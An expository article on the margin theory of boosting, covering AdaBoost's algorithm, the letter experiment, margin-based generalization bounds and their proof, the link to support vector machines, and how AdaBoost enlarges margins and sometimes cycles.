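# The margin theory of boosting, and why it fails to explain classifiers that fit noisy labels

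## What is boosting, and what was puzzling about it?

Boosting is a machine learning method that combines many crude classifiers into an accurate one. A classifier is a rule that assigns labels to cases, such as "spam" or "not spam" to emails. Boosting trains simple classifiers one after another, focuses each new one on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and takes a weighted vote of them all. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced the best-known version, AdaBoost, in 1995. Experimenters were soon puzzled to find that the vote often kept improving on new cases long after it had classified all its training cases correctly.

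In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) attributed this to margins, the sizes of the majorities by which the vote gets its training cases right. Critics accept their theorems but doubt how much they explain. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) argue that margins cannot account for classifiers that fit mislabelled data perfectly and still predict well.

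### Training error, test error and overfitting

A learning algorithm builds a classifier from a training set of examples, each with a description x and a label y. When there are two classes, the labels are −1 and +1. The training error is the share of these examples that the classifier gets wrong. The test error is the share it gets wrong in a separate set not used in training, and it estimates how often the classifier will err on new cases from the same source.

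A classifier can have low training error but high test error. For example, a table that stores every training example and guesses at random on everything else has zero training error, but it does no better than chance on new examples. In overfitting, a milder and more common form of this problem, the classifier fits accidental patterns in the training set, so its test error rises while its training error falls.

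The traditional protection is to choose from a restricted class of classifiers. The usual measure of a class's richness is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that members of the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive above this threshold" on a line have VC dimension 1, because no threshold makes the left of two points positive and the right one negative.

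### Trees, forests and neighbours

The simple classifiers combined in a vote are called base classifiers, and they are usually decision trees. A decision tree tests one feature of the case (such as whether the width is above 5), chooses the next test based on the result, and gives a label when no tests remain. C4.5 and CART are two standard programs for growing trees from data. A tree with a single test is a stump. Beja-Battais (2023), in *Overview of AdaBoost*, calls stumps the most natural base classifiers and says that most practical uses of AdaBoost rely on them. The experiments that caused the puzzle, however, used full trees.

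Bagging and random forests, both introduced by the statistician Leo Breiman, also make trees vote. Bagging grows each tree on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement from the training set and is the same size as that set. Every tree gets an equal vote. A random forest adds more randomness. At each question, the program looks at only a few randomly chosen features and picks the best question it can find among those.

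Random forests usually have zero training error, for a reason given in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015). Common software grows each tree until it classifies its whole bootstrap sample correctly. Each training example appears in about 63% of the bootstrap samples, so with enough trees, a majority were trained on it and vote for its training label.

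The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives a case the label of the closest training example. It reaches zero training error without any vote, because every training example is closest to itself.

### Noisy labels, and two meanings of "interpolate"

A perfect training score looks harmless when the labels are correct. Wyner and colleagues give a simple example with noisy labels. Points are spread evenly over a square, and each has label +1 with probability 0.75, regardless of its position. The best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, always predicts the more likely label, which here is +1 everywhere. It is still wrong in 25% of cases, and this rate, the Bayes error, is the lowest any method can achieve.

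About a quarter of the training labels in this example are −1 and disagree with the Bayes classifier. Such disagreement is called label noise, and the share of labels that disagree is the noise rate, η. Experimenters often add noise by replacing a share q of the labels, called the corruption level, with random ones. With two classes, half of the random labels match the ones they replace, so initially clean data end up with a noise rate of q/2.

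A classifier that reproduces all the training labels must differ from the Bayes classifier at a quarter of the training points. How much this raises its error on new data depends on its predictions between those points. The one-nearest-neighbour rule does badly because it copies a single noisy label. It errs whenever the copied label and the new one differ, which happens with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. Its excess error, the amount above the Bayes error, is 12.5 percentage points, and more data will not remove it. In general, the rule's error with unlimited data is at most twice the Bayes error, a classical result that Belkin and colleagues cite.

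A method is consistent if its excess error tends to zero as the training set grows. Wyner and colleagues say that many statisticians believe a classifier with zero training error cannot be consistent, and they argue against this belief.

The word "interpolate" has two meanings in this literature. Wyner and colleagues apply it to any classifier with zero classification error on the training set, or more plainly, one that *fits every label*. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, use it more strictly, for a function that *interpolates exactly*, meaning that it outputs the training value itself at every training point and so has zero squared error there.

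A boosted vote can fit every label while staying far from exact interpolation. Its weights sum to one, so it produces a number between −1 and 1, and the sign of that number is the predicted label. If the vote comes to 0.2 on an example with label +1, the predicted label is correct, but the squared error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64.

### How AdaBoost works

*A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) explains boosting with the example of a gambler who wants a program to predict horse races. The gambler consults an expert who cannot state a general strategy but can always look at a set of races and give a rule of thumb that does slightly better than guessing. The gambler must decide which races to show the expert and how to combine the rules. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had posed the abstract version of this problem, asking whether any method that does slightly better than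 chance can be turned into one that is as accurate as one likes. Schapire proved in 1989 that it can, and AdaBoost made doing so practical.

For two classes and m training examples, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Give every example the same weight, D₁(i) = 1/m.
2. In round t, train a base classifier hₜ on the weighted examples.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that hₜ gets wrong. The sum is its weighted error εₜ, and its edge is γₜ = ½ − εₜ.
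4. Give hₜ the vote weight αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ). This is zero for a classifier no better than a coin toss and grows as the error shrinks.
5. Update the example weights: Dₜ₊₁(i) = Dₜ(i) · exp(−αₜ yᵢ hₜ(xᵢ)) / Zₜ. The product yᵢhₜ(xᵢ) is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a mistake, so mistakes gain weight and correct answers lose it. Dividing by Zₜ makes the new weights sum to one.
6. After T rounds, predict the sign of α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + …, summed over all rounds.

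Some textbooks leave out the ½ in step 4 and raise only the weights of the misclassified examples, which produces the same classifier.

If ten examples each have weight 1/10 and the first base classifier gets three of them wrong, its error is 0.3 and its vote weight is ½ ln(7/3), about 0.42. The update multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by √(7/3), about 1.53, and the weight of each correctly classified example by √(3/7), about 0.65. After rescaling, the three misclassified examples have weight 1/6 each and the other seven have 1/14 each, so the mistakes carry exactly half the total weight. This happens in every round, whatever the error was. The classifier just trained would therefore do no better than a coin toss on the new weights, so the next one has to be different.

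Suppose the second classifier gets those three right and misses two of the other seven. Its error is 2/14, and its vote weight is about 0.90. The third misses three of the five examples that both earlier classifiers got right. These now weigh 1/24 each, so its error is 1/8 and its vote weight is about 0.97. At most one classifier misses each example, and any two vote weights add up to more than the third. The vote is therefore right on all ten examples after three rounds, although the individual classifiers made three, two and three mistakes.

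Freund and Schapire proved that if every base classifier has an edge of at least γ, AdaBoost's training error after T rounds is at most exp(−2γ²T), a bound that shrinks exponentially with T. But AdaBoost does not automatically stop when the training error reaches zero. The examples still have unequal weights, the base learner can still find a classifier with an edge on them, and the vote keeps changing.

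### The letter experiment

Schapire and colleagues showed the effect of those extra rounds on a benchmark called "letter". It consists of 20,000 images of capital letters in 20 fonts, randomly distorted and each reduced to 16 numbers. They trained on 16,000 images and tested on the other 4,000. There are 26 classes, so they used a multiclass version of boosting, and they grew the trees with C4.5.

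| Classifier | Test error |
| --- | --- |
| One C4.5 tree | 13.8% |
| 1,000 bagged trees | 6.6% |
| AdaBoost, 5 trees | 8.4% |
| AdaBoost, 1,000 trees | 3.1% |

After five trees, AdaBoost already had zero training error. Adding another 995 trees could not lower it further, but it cut the test error by nearly two thirds, from roughly 336 misclassified letters to 124. The final 1,000 trees had more than two million nodes in total, while the training set had 16,000 examples.

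These figures come from single runs, but with 4,000 test images, chance accounts for only a few tenths of a percentage point, far too little to produce such a drop. Others had already seen the effect. Harris Drucker and Corinna Cortes saw it first, and Breiman and Ross Quinlan, who wrote C4.5, had also seen it.

### Why theory had pointed the other way

Freund and Schapire first analyzed test error using the VC dimension. They showed that, with high probability, the test error is at most the training error plus a complexity term of order √(Td/m), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here T is the number of rounds, d is the VC dimension of the class of base classifiers, and m is the number of training examples. The term grows with T because each round adds another classifier and vote weight, which enlarges the set of votes the algorithm could have produced.

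Between round 5 and round 1,000 on the letter data, the training error stays at zero while T grows 200-fold, so the complexity term grows about 14-fold. Anyone who relied on the formula would have expected test error to fall while the training error was falling, and then to climb. They would have stopped at around five trees, with a test error of 8.4%.

The experiment did not contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper bound on the error. The error can fall while the bound rises. The bound was also very loose. Even with d as small as 16, Td/m reaches 1 at round 1,000, where the bound is useless because the error can never exceed 100%. The mistake was to expect the error to rise because the bound does. Freund and Schapire acknowledge that boosting can overfit when it runs for too long, but a theory that predicts overfitting every time cannot explain why it so often doesn't happen.

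Averaging the votes of many trees smooths out their individual quirks. This explains bagging fairly well, since bagging helps most when the trees vary a lot from one training sample to the next, but it explains boosting less well. Schapire and colleagues boosted stumps on an artificial problem called "ringnorm", repeating the training 1,000 times on samples of 300 examples. The average error fell from 40.6% to 12.2%, while the part of it due to variation between samples, by Breiman's definition, rose from 6.7% to 8.0%. They did not check whether that rise was statistically significant, but a reduction in variation cannot explain the drop in error.

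A vote can also be far more complex than the classifiers in it. Schapire and colleagues give an extreme example that uses the two constant classifiers and single-point rules, which give one label at a single point and the opposite label everywhere else. The single-point rules have a VC dimension of only 3, because none of them can split four points two against two. For each of the m training examples, the vote includes a single-point rule that singles out that example and labels it correctly, plus a constant vote for +1 if the example is positive or −1 if it is negative. The combined vote is right on every training example, whatever the labels are, but it is tied everywhere else, so it has learned nothing about new points.

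So a classifier with zero training error after many rounds can be excellent, as on the letter data, or useless. The useless one differs in that its vote is correct on each training example by a majority of only 2 votes out of 2m. Training error depends only on whether the majority is correct, and Schapire and colleagues based their explanation on the size of the majority.

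## Why should large margins on training data mean few errors on new data?

The margin of a training example measures how large a majority the vote gives to its label. When the vote weights are scaled to sum to one, the margin is the weight of the base classifiers that predict the given label minus the weight of those that predict the other label. If the base classifiers h₁, h₂, … have scaled weights a₁, a₂, …, the vote on a case x is f(x) = a₁h₁(x) + a₂h₂(x) + …, and an example (x, y) has margin y·f(x).

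Margins range from −1, when all the base classifiers are wrong, to 1, when all are right. The vote is correct when the margin is positive, and a tie counts as an error in the theorems below. With more than two classes, the margin is the weight of the correct label minus the largest weight of any wrong label.

In the ten-example run of AdaBoost described earlier, the vote weights of about 0.42, 0.90 and 0.97 become 0.185, 0.391 and 0.424 when scaled to sum to 1. The two examples that every classifier got right have margin 1. The three that the first classifier got wrong have margin 1 − 2 × 0.185, or 0.63. The two that the second got wrong have margin 0.22, and the three that the third got wrong have margin 0.15. The training error is zero, but it would also be zero if every margin were 0.01. The margin distribution, which gives the share of examples with margin at most θ for every θ, would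 differ between the two cases. Here it is 0% at θ = 0.1, 30% at 0.2 and 50% at 0.3.

### Two theorems about votes

Schapire and colleagues proved their first theorem for a finite class H of base classifiers, such as all trees of a given size over features that take only a few values. They assumed that the m training examples come independently from the same source as the new cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every vote over H satisfies this inequality for every θ above zero:

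error on new cases ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + O(√[(ln m · ln|H| / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / m])

Here |H| is the number of classifiers in the base class, and O(…) means "at most a constant times". The O(…) part is the complexity term. Theorem 2 covers infinite base classes, such as trees that can split a continuous feature at any threshold. Its bound has the same form, with d·ln²(m/d) in place of ln m · ln|H|, where d is the VC dimension of the base class.

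The number of voters, T, appears in neither theorem, so adding voters does not by itself loosen either bound. An older bound does depend on T. *COS 511*, Zheng's (2008) notes on a lecture by Schapire, gives a version with the complexity term √[(T ln|H| + T ln(m/T) + ln(1/δ)) / m]. With a million possible base classifiers and 16,000 examples, this term is about 0.08 for 5 voters and more than 1 for 1,000, ignoring constants.

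The theorems also hold for every vote over H, whether it comes from AdaBoost, bagging, random forests or weights chosen by hand. As Kun (2015) points out in an exposition of the proof, they are about voting schemes in general rather than boosting in particular. To explain AdaBoost's success, one also has to show that it produces large margins.

Because the inequality holds for all θ at once, one can choose θ after seeing the margins, picking the value that gives the lowest bound. A larger θ reduces the complexity term but can increase the fraction of training examples with margins below θ.

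The bound depends on the base class as well as the margin. Its complexity term depends on ln|H|/θ², where ln|H| is roughly the length of the description needed to pick out one classifier from the class, so a class can be very large without making the term large. Halving the margin increases the term as much as quadrupling the description length. A vote of stumps with margins of 0.1 can have the same complexity term as a vote of trees with margins of 0.5, if a tree takes 25 times as long to describe as a stump. For this reason, Schapire and colleagues warn that margins alone may not show which of two methods will predict better.

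### The proof: polling the voters

Any proof has to account for how rich the class of votes is. In the lecture notes *Boosting*, Hsu (2020) points out that the VC dimension of all votes over H can be as large as |H|, while that of H itself is at most the base-2 logarithm of |H|. For a million base classifiers, these limits are a million and about 20. A bound that treats all votes alike could therefore require a very large number of examples. Schapire and colleagues avoided this problem by showing that a vote with large margins is close to a much simpler vote.

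In the lecture that Zheng recorded, Schapire compared the idea to an election survey. When one side has a big lead, a small random sample of voters is enough to name the winner. Here the voters are base classifiers. We draw N of them at random with replacement, picking each with probability equal to its scaled vote weight, and form a poll g in which each draw gets one equal vote. On any case x, the average of g(x) over all possible polls equals f(x). By a standard inequality for averages of independent draws, the chance that g(x) differs from f(x) by more than θ/2 in a given direction is at most exp(−Nθ²/8).

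Suppose an example has a margin of 0.5 and we poll 100 classifiers. The chance that the poll shows a margin of 0.25 or less is at most 4.4%, and the chance that it reverses the result is below four in a million. These bounds are the same whether the full vote has a thousand members or a million. If the margin is only 0.02, a lead of 51 to 49, we need to poll 62,500 classifiers to get within half the margin with the same reliability.

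The proof uses polls as a bridge between new data and training data.

1. *From the vote to the polls, on new data.* Where the vote is wrong, its margin is zero or less, so a poll rarely shows a margin above θ/2 there. The vote's error is therefore at most the probability that a random poll has a margin of θ/2 or less on a new case, plus exp(−Nθ²/8).
2. *From new data to training data, for the polls.* Fix one poll. The share of training examples on which its margin is θ/2 or less will be close to the probability of the same event on a new case. The chance that the share falls short by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²). There are at most |H|^N different polls, and only N + 1 values of the threshold matter, because an average of N votes of ±1 takes only N + 1 values. Adding up all the chances of failure (a union bound) gives at most (N + 1)·|H|^N·exp(−2mε²). To make this small, ε has to be about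 √(N ln|H| / 2m).
3. *From the polls back to the vote, on training data.* Where the vote's margin is above θ, a poll rarely shows θ/2 or less. So the share of training examples on which a random poll has a margin of θ/2 or less is at most the share on which the vote's own margin is θ or less, plus another exp(−Nθ²/8).

Putting the steps together, and allowing for a free choice of N, Schapire and colleagues obtained

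error on new cases ≤ (share with margin at most θ) + 2·exp(−Nθ²/8) + √[ln(N(N + 1)²|H|^N / δ) / 2m].

A larger poll approximates the vote more closely, which shrinks the middle term, but there are more possible large polls, which raises the last term. Setting N = (4/θ²)·ln(m/ln|H|) makes the middle term 2√(ln|H|/m) and the last term roughly √(2 ln m ln|H| / (mθ²)), which gives Theorem 1. For an infinite class there are infinitely many polls, but the VC dimension limits the number of ways N base classifiers can label a finite set of points, and counting those labellings instead of the polls gives Theorem 2.

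A poll has N members however many voters there are, so the number of voters does not appear in the bound. The bound depends on the margin because N has to grow as 1/θ². Schapire and colleagues describe the result as a roundabout return to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler rules deserve more trust. A vote with large margins is close to a simple rule, even if it has two million nodes.

The argument matters most for long votes. Hsu notes that if every base classifier has an edge of at least γ, AdaBoost needs only about (ln m)/(2γ²) rounds to classify the whole training set correctly. A vote that short is no bigger than a poll, so a bound based on the number of voters can already cover it. But such a bound isn't useful for the hundreds of further rounds that experimenters ran, which caused the puzzle.

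### How large is the bound?

Schapire and colleagues found that √(2 ln m ln|H| / (mθ²)) approximates everything in the bound except the first part quite well when θ is at most 1/2, the failure probability is 1% and the class contains at least a million base classifiers. The table gives the value of this approximation for a class of a million.

| Training examples | θ = 1/2 | θ = 1/4 | θ = 1/8 | θ = 1/20 |
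| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 3.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

A coin toss has an error of 0.5 on two classes, so several of these values carry no information. Even with 10,000 examples and every margin above one half, the bound guarantees only that the vote errs on no more than about a third of new cases. The paper describes its bounds as "still very loose" and meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples, and the bounds of Theorem 2 are even looser.

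The bound is far worse for the letter data, the case that the theory was meant to explain, because the class of possible trees is much larger than a million. The boosted trees had about 2,000 nodes each, including about 1,000 tests, and each test used one of 16 features. The choice of features alone allows 16¹⁰⁰⁰ different trees, so ln|H| is at least 2,770. With 16,000 examples and θ = 1/2, the two-class formula then gives a bound on the test error of about 3.7, or 370%, while the actual test error was 3.1%.

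Schapire and colleagues therefore claimed only that the bounds explain the shape of the error curves. On the letter data, according to Zheng's notes, 7.7% of the training examples had margins of 0.5 or less after 5 rounds, and the smallest margin was 0.14. After 100 rounds the smallest margin was 0.52, and the test error had fallen from 8.4% to 3.3%. At θ = 1/2, the first part of the bound drops from 7.7% to zero over those rounds, while the complexity term stays the same. By round 1,000 the smallest margin had risen only to 0.55, and the test error had fallen only to 3.1%. So the bound falls steeply and then flattens out when the test error does, whereas the bound based on the number of voters rises throughout.

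This is an advantage over the older theory, but weaker than a prediction, because the error need not rise or fall with its upper bound. When the bound is above 1, its fall shows that larger margins let us prove a tighter bound, but only suggests that they reduced the test error.

The authors hoped for tighter bounds but doubted that a perfect theory was possible. A theorem that covers every base learner and every source of data must hold for the worst of them, and its assumptions leave out structure that real problems have. Tighter bounds did follow. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) gives the best possible form for finite classes, up to constants, and *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026) does so for AdaBoost with base classes of finite VC dimension. But no valid bound can fall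 below the Bayes error. If a vote fits every noisy label with a margin above θ, only the complexity term is left in the bound, so that term must be at least as large as the Bayes error.

### A vote that can fit any labels

The vote of single-point rules described earlier is a good test of the theory because it has zero training error but learns nothing. It classifies each of its m training examples correctly by only 2 votes out of 2m, so every margin is 1/m.

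With 1,000 training examples that all have a margin of 0.001, Theorem 2 gives no guarantee for any choice of θ. If θ is 0.001 or more, every example has a margin of at most θ, so the first part of the bound is already 1. If θ is smaller, the first part is zero, but the complexity term, leaving out constants, is above 300. More data would not help, because the margins shrink as 1/m, so the complexity term grows with m even at the largest usable θ.

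A random poll would need on the order of a million draws to detect a lead of 2 votes among 2,000 voters, far more than the number of voters. Most small polls do not even include the one rule that singles out the example in question, so no simpler vote can stand in for this one.

A better choice of weights would not help either. Suppose that half of the m training labels are positive and half negative. A constant classifier is right on exactly half of the examples. A single-point rule that classifies its one example correctly is also right on every example with the opposite label, so it gets m/2 + 1 examples right and m/2 − 1 wrong. Its average margin over the training set is therefore 2/m, and no other member of the class has a higher one. A weighted vote cannot have a higher average margin than its best member, so its minimum margin is at most 2/m for any choice of weights.

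The idea that voting smooths out the quirks of individual classifiers gives the wrong answer here, because it implies that a vote should usually predict better than its members do on average. Schapire and colleagues add that AdaBoost, given these base classifiers, would slowly but surely arrive at such a combination, which makes no training errors but predicts new data very poorly.

Their second reason to distrust such a vote is that one can construct it for any labels. This reason is weaker than the one based on margins, because a method that can fit any labels can still predict well. The one-nearest-neighbour rule can fit any labels as long as no two examples coincide, yet with unlimited data and noise-free labels it is as good as any classifier can be.

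### The link to support vector machines

Researchers had used margins to explain good predictions before applying them to boosting. Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues had designed the support vector machine around them. It represents each case as a point in a space with many coordinates and separates the two classes there with a flat boundary. A rule that is curved in the original coordinates can become flat in the larger space. For example, the rule "positive if 2x⁵ − 5x² + x > 10" is linear once the coordinates include x, x² and x⁵. Many boundaries may separate the training data perfectly, and Vapnik's method picks the one with the largest minimum margin. Peter Bartlett, who proved the 1998 theorems with three collaborators, had also proved a similar margin bound for neural networks with small weights. A slightly weaker version of Theorem 1 is a special case of that bound.

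A boosted vote is also a flat boundary if the base classifiers' answers on a case x are treated as its coordinates, h(x), and the vote weights as a vector α. In both boosting and support vector machines, the margin of an example is y(α·h(x)) divided by the sizes of α and h(x), but the two methods define size differently, as Freund and Schapire explain. Boosting uses the 1-norm for α, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For h(x), it uses the largest absolute value among the coordinates, which is 1 when every answer is ±1. A support vector machine uses the 2-norm, or ordinary Euclidean length, for both.

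The difference is slight with few coordinates but can be enormous with millions. Freund and Schapire consider labels that follow a majority vote of k base classifiers out of a much larger number, n. If k is odd, the majority wins by at least one vote, so the boosting margin is at least 1/k. The Euclidean margin for the same vote is only guaranteed to be at least 1/√(kn). With 9 relevant classifiers out of a million, these lower bounds are about 0.11 and 0.0003. Boosting therefore has an advantage when a few of the base classifiers determine the label. Schapire and colleagues suggest that boosting suits problems where all the coordinates have a similar range, such as ±1, and that support vector machines suit those where the Euclidean length of h(x) is likely to be small.

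The two methods also search their huge spaces differently. Boosting uses the base learner to find one useful coordinate at a time, while a support vector machine uses a kernel, a function that computes the necessary products between cases without writing out the coordinates.

The proofs of their margin bounds are similar. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) proved a tight bound for flat boundaries on data that lie within a ball of radius 1. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, just as the bounds for votes do not depend on the number of voters. Their proof uses the 1998 framework but, instead of taking a random poll, projects the boundary at random into a space with fewer dimensions and rounds the result to a point on a grid. A large margin again ensures that this approximation gives nearly the same answers as the original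 boundary, and the grid has few enough points for a union bound.

A basic support vector machine is designed to maximise the minimum margin. AdaBoost has no step that explicitly does this, and Freund and Schapire call maximising the minimum margin only an approximate description of what it does.

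## How does AdaBoost enlarge margins, and when can it?

The bounds in the previous section hold for any vote, so they help to explain AdaBoost's success only if AdaBoost produces large margins. Schapire and colleagues proved that it does so if its base classifiers keep a large enough edge. Their Theorem 5 uses only the weighted errors ε₁, …, ε_T from the T rounds of boosting. With two classes, and for any θ of zero or more,

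share of training examples with margin at most θ ≤ the product over all rounds t of 2√[εₜ^(1−θ) · (1 − εₜ)^(1+θ)]

The proof follows from the way AdaBoost updates its example weights.

1. Let F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … be the vote before scaling, and let A be the sum of the vote weights. The margin of an example is yF(x)/A. If it is at most θ, then θA − yF(x) is at least zero, so exp(θA − yF(x)) is at least 1. This exponential is positive for all other examples too, so its average over the training set is at least the share of examples with margin at most θ.
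2. In each round, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of example i by exp(−αₜyᵢhₜ(xᵢ)) / Zₜ. The weight starts at 1/m and ends at exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) / (m·Z₁Z₂⋯Z_T). The final weights sum to one, so the average of exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) equals Z₁Z₂⋯Z_T.
3. Before the update in round t, the correctly classified examples have total weight 1 − εₜ, and the mistakes have εₜ. The update multiplies the former by exp(−αₜ) and the latter by exp(αₜ). With AdaBoost's choice of αₜ, both products equal √(εₜ(1 − εₜ)), so Zₜ = 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)).
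4. The remaining factor, exp(θA), is the product of the terms exp(θαₜ) = ((1 − εₜ)/εₜ)^(θ/2). Multiplying these by the Zₜ gives the theorem.

If every edge is at least γ and θ is below 2γ, the bound is at most

[√((1 − 2γ)^(1−θ) · (1 + 2γ)^(1+θ))]^T

At θ = 0 this gives the earlier result that the training error shrinks exponentially. For larger θ the bound shrinks more slowly. If γ = 0.1, so that the weighted errors are 40%, each round multiplies the bound for θ = 0.05 by about 0.990. After 1,000 rounds the bound is about 0.0035%, which is less than one example in a training set of 16,000, so every margin must be above 0.05. For θ = 0.1, each round multiplies the bound by 0.99986, and after 1,000 rounds it is still 87%. For θ slightly above 0.1, the bound does not fall.

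In practice, the weighted errors tend to rise as boosting continues, because the reweighted examples get harder to classify. The bound remains useful if the errors rise slowly enough. Schapire and colleagues concluded from their theorems that boosting can do badly only if there is too little data for the complexity of the base classifiers, or if the weighted errors grow too large too quickly. They called this description incomplete, since boosting often succeeds where the theorems give no guarantee.

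### When is there always an edge?

The base learner must find an edge however AdaBoost reweights the examples. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) shows what this requirement amounts to by treating boosting as a game between two players. One picks a training example and the other picks a base classifier. The second player wins a point if the classifier is right on the example and loses a point if it is wrong.

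Both players may choose at random. A random choice of example is a set of example weights, and a random choice of classifier is a vote. Against a given set of example weights, a classifier wins on average (1 − ε) − ε, which is twice its edge. On a given example, a vote wins on average its margin. John von Neumann's minmax theorem states that in such a game neither player gains by moving second, if both play as well as possible. Therefore

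the smallest value, over all example weights, of twice the best edge = the largest minimum margin that any vote achieves

So every reweighting of the data has a base classifier with edge at least γ exactly when some vote gives every example a margin of at least 2γ. If such a vote exists, its average margin is at least 2γ under any example weights. This average equals twice the average edge of the vote's members, so at least one member has an edge of at least γ. Proving the converse requires von Neumann's theorem.

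For example, suppose there are three training examples and three base classifiers, each wrong on a different example. If the examples have equal weights, every classifier has a weighted error of 1/3 and an edge of 1/6. Any other weighting gives some example less than 1/3 of the total weight, and the classifier that misses it has a larger edge, so the best edge is never below 1/6. When the three classifiers vote equally, each example gets two correct votes and one wrong vote, for a margin of 1/3, which is twice that edge.

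The weak-learning assumption, that the base learner always finds an edge, is therefore an assumption that a margin exists, and noisy labels can make that assumption false. Theorem 5 shows that AdaBoost can find a vote with a sizeable margin if there is one, but it does not explain why real data should allow one.

The theorem also guarantees a smaller margin than the one that exists. The table assumes that the base learner finds an edge of at least γ in every round.

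| Edge γ | Weighted error | Minimum margin that some vote achieves | Margin that Theorem 5 guarantees in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 45% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.46 |

AdaBoost's guaranteed margin is slightly more than half the largest possible margin. Schapire and colleagues mention that a slightly different algorithm can reach any margin below 2γ, but only if it is given γ in advance.

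A positive margin can also be too small to help. The useless vote of single-point rules described earlier gives every example a margin of 1/m, so those rules satisfy the weak-learning assumption with an edge of 1/(2m). With 1,000 examples the edge is 0.0005, and the bound guarantees zero training error only after about 14 million rounds.

### Descent on the exponential loss

The proof of Theorem 5 also shows that AdaBoost minimises the exponential loss, which is the average of exp(−yF(x)) over the training set. This loss is large when the vote is badly wrong on some examples and close to zero when the unscaled vote is right on all of them by a wide majority. In *Boosting Algorithms*, Bühlmann and Hothorn credit Breiman with observing that AdaBoost is a form of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly steps in a direction that lowers a function.

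AdaBoost changes the vote weight of one base classifier at a time. The slope of the loss in a classifier's direction depends on its weighted error, and Beja-Battais gives a short proof that the loss falls most steeply for the classifier with the smallest weighted error. AdaBoost then moves in that direction until the loss stops falling. A step of size α multiplies the loss by (1 − ε)exp(−α) + ε·exp(α), where ε is the classifier's weighted error. This factor is smallest at α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is the vote weight AdaBoost uses.

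This explains why margins keep growing after the training error reaches zero. Each example's weight is proportional to its term in the loss, exp(−yF(x)), or exp(−A × margin). An example with margin 0.1 has about 7 times the weight of one with margin 0.3 when A is 10, and about 22,000 times when A is 50. As the vote weights accumulate and A grows, AdaBoost concentrates on the examples with the smallest margins, even if the vote already classifies every example correctly.

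But a low loss does not by itself imply large margins. Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2004) point out in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost* that any vote that classifies every training example correctly can be scaled up until its loss is as close to zero as one likes, without changing its margins. If every margin is 0.001, a total vote weight of 100,000 brings the loss down to exp(−100). Another method could minimise the same loss and end up with tiny margins, so AdaBoost's large margins must come from the way it minimises the loss.

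### Does AdaBoost find the largest minimum margin?

Suppose we fix the total vote weight A and look for the vote with the lowest exponential loss. If a vote has minimum margin μ, its loss is at most exp(−Aμ), and at least exp(−Aμ)/m because one of the m examples has that margin. With 1,000 examples, a vote with minimum margin 0.20 must have a lower loss than one with minimum margin 0.15 once A exceeds about 138. As A grows, the minimum margin of the lowest-loss vote must therefore approach the largest possible value.

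Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, showed that boosting follows this sequence of best votes approximately, and in some cases exactly. The match is closest when boosting takes very small steps. As Liang and Sur (2020) summarise the result in *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers*, AdaBoost with infinitesimal steps converges to a maximum-margin classifier if some vote is right on every training example. Margins here are measured relative to the 1-norm of the vote weights.

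The largest minimum margin also limits how many rounds boosting needs to reach zero training error. That number is at most proportional to one over the square of the margin, apart from a logarithmic factor in the number of examples. In a model with normally distributed features, Liang and Sur found that boosting with suitably scaled steps gets close to the maximum-margin classifier in fewer rounds when there are more features per example.

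Standard AdaBoost takes full steps, and for years nobody knew whether it always reached the maximum margin too. Rudin and colleagues answered this by tracking the weights on the training examples from round to round. They found that in many small problems the weights settle into a repeating cycle.

In the problem with three examples and three classifiers, the weights approach 0.19, 0.31 and 0.50 and rotate among the examples. The base learner picks the classifier that misses the lightest example, and the update raises that example's weight to one half. AdaBoost uses the three classifiers in turn, so they end up with equal shares of the vote and every margin tends to 1/3, the maximum. Theorem 5 with the smallest possible edge, 1/6, guarantees a margin of only 0.17. AdaBoost does better because the weights move away from equal weights, which would be hardest for the base learner, and the edge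 along the cycle is 0.31.

AdaBoost can also settle into a cycle that keeps it from reaching the maximum margin. Rudin and colleagues constructed a problem with eight examples and eight base classifiers in which some vote gives every example a margin of 3/8. Starting from equal example weights, AdaBoost can enter a cycle that uses only three of the classifiers, and its minimum margin then converges to 1/3. From some other starting weights, it reaches 3/8.

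AdaBoost can also fall short of the maximum margin when the base learner does not always return the classifier with the largest edge. In an example with four training cases, AdaBoost reaches the maximum of 1/2 if the base learner always returns that classifier. If the base learner may return any classifier with an edge of at least 1/4, the margin can stop at 1/3. This matters in practice because programs such as CART do not always find the best tree.

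Rudin and colleagues also asked whether the example weights always end up in a cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) gives a computer-assisted counterexample in which the weights never approach a cycle. The margins may still converge. Belanich and Ortiz had already proved that they do under certain conditions, including that ties between base classifiers eventually stop.

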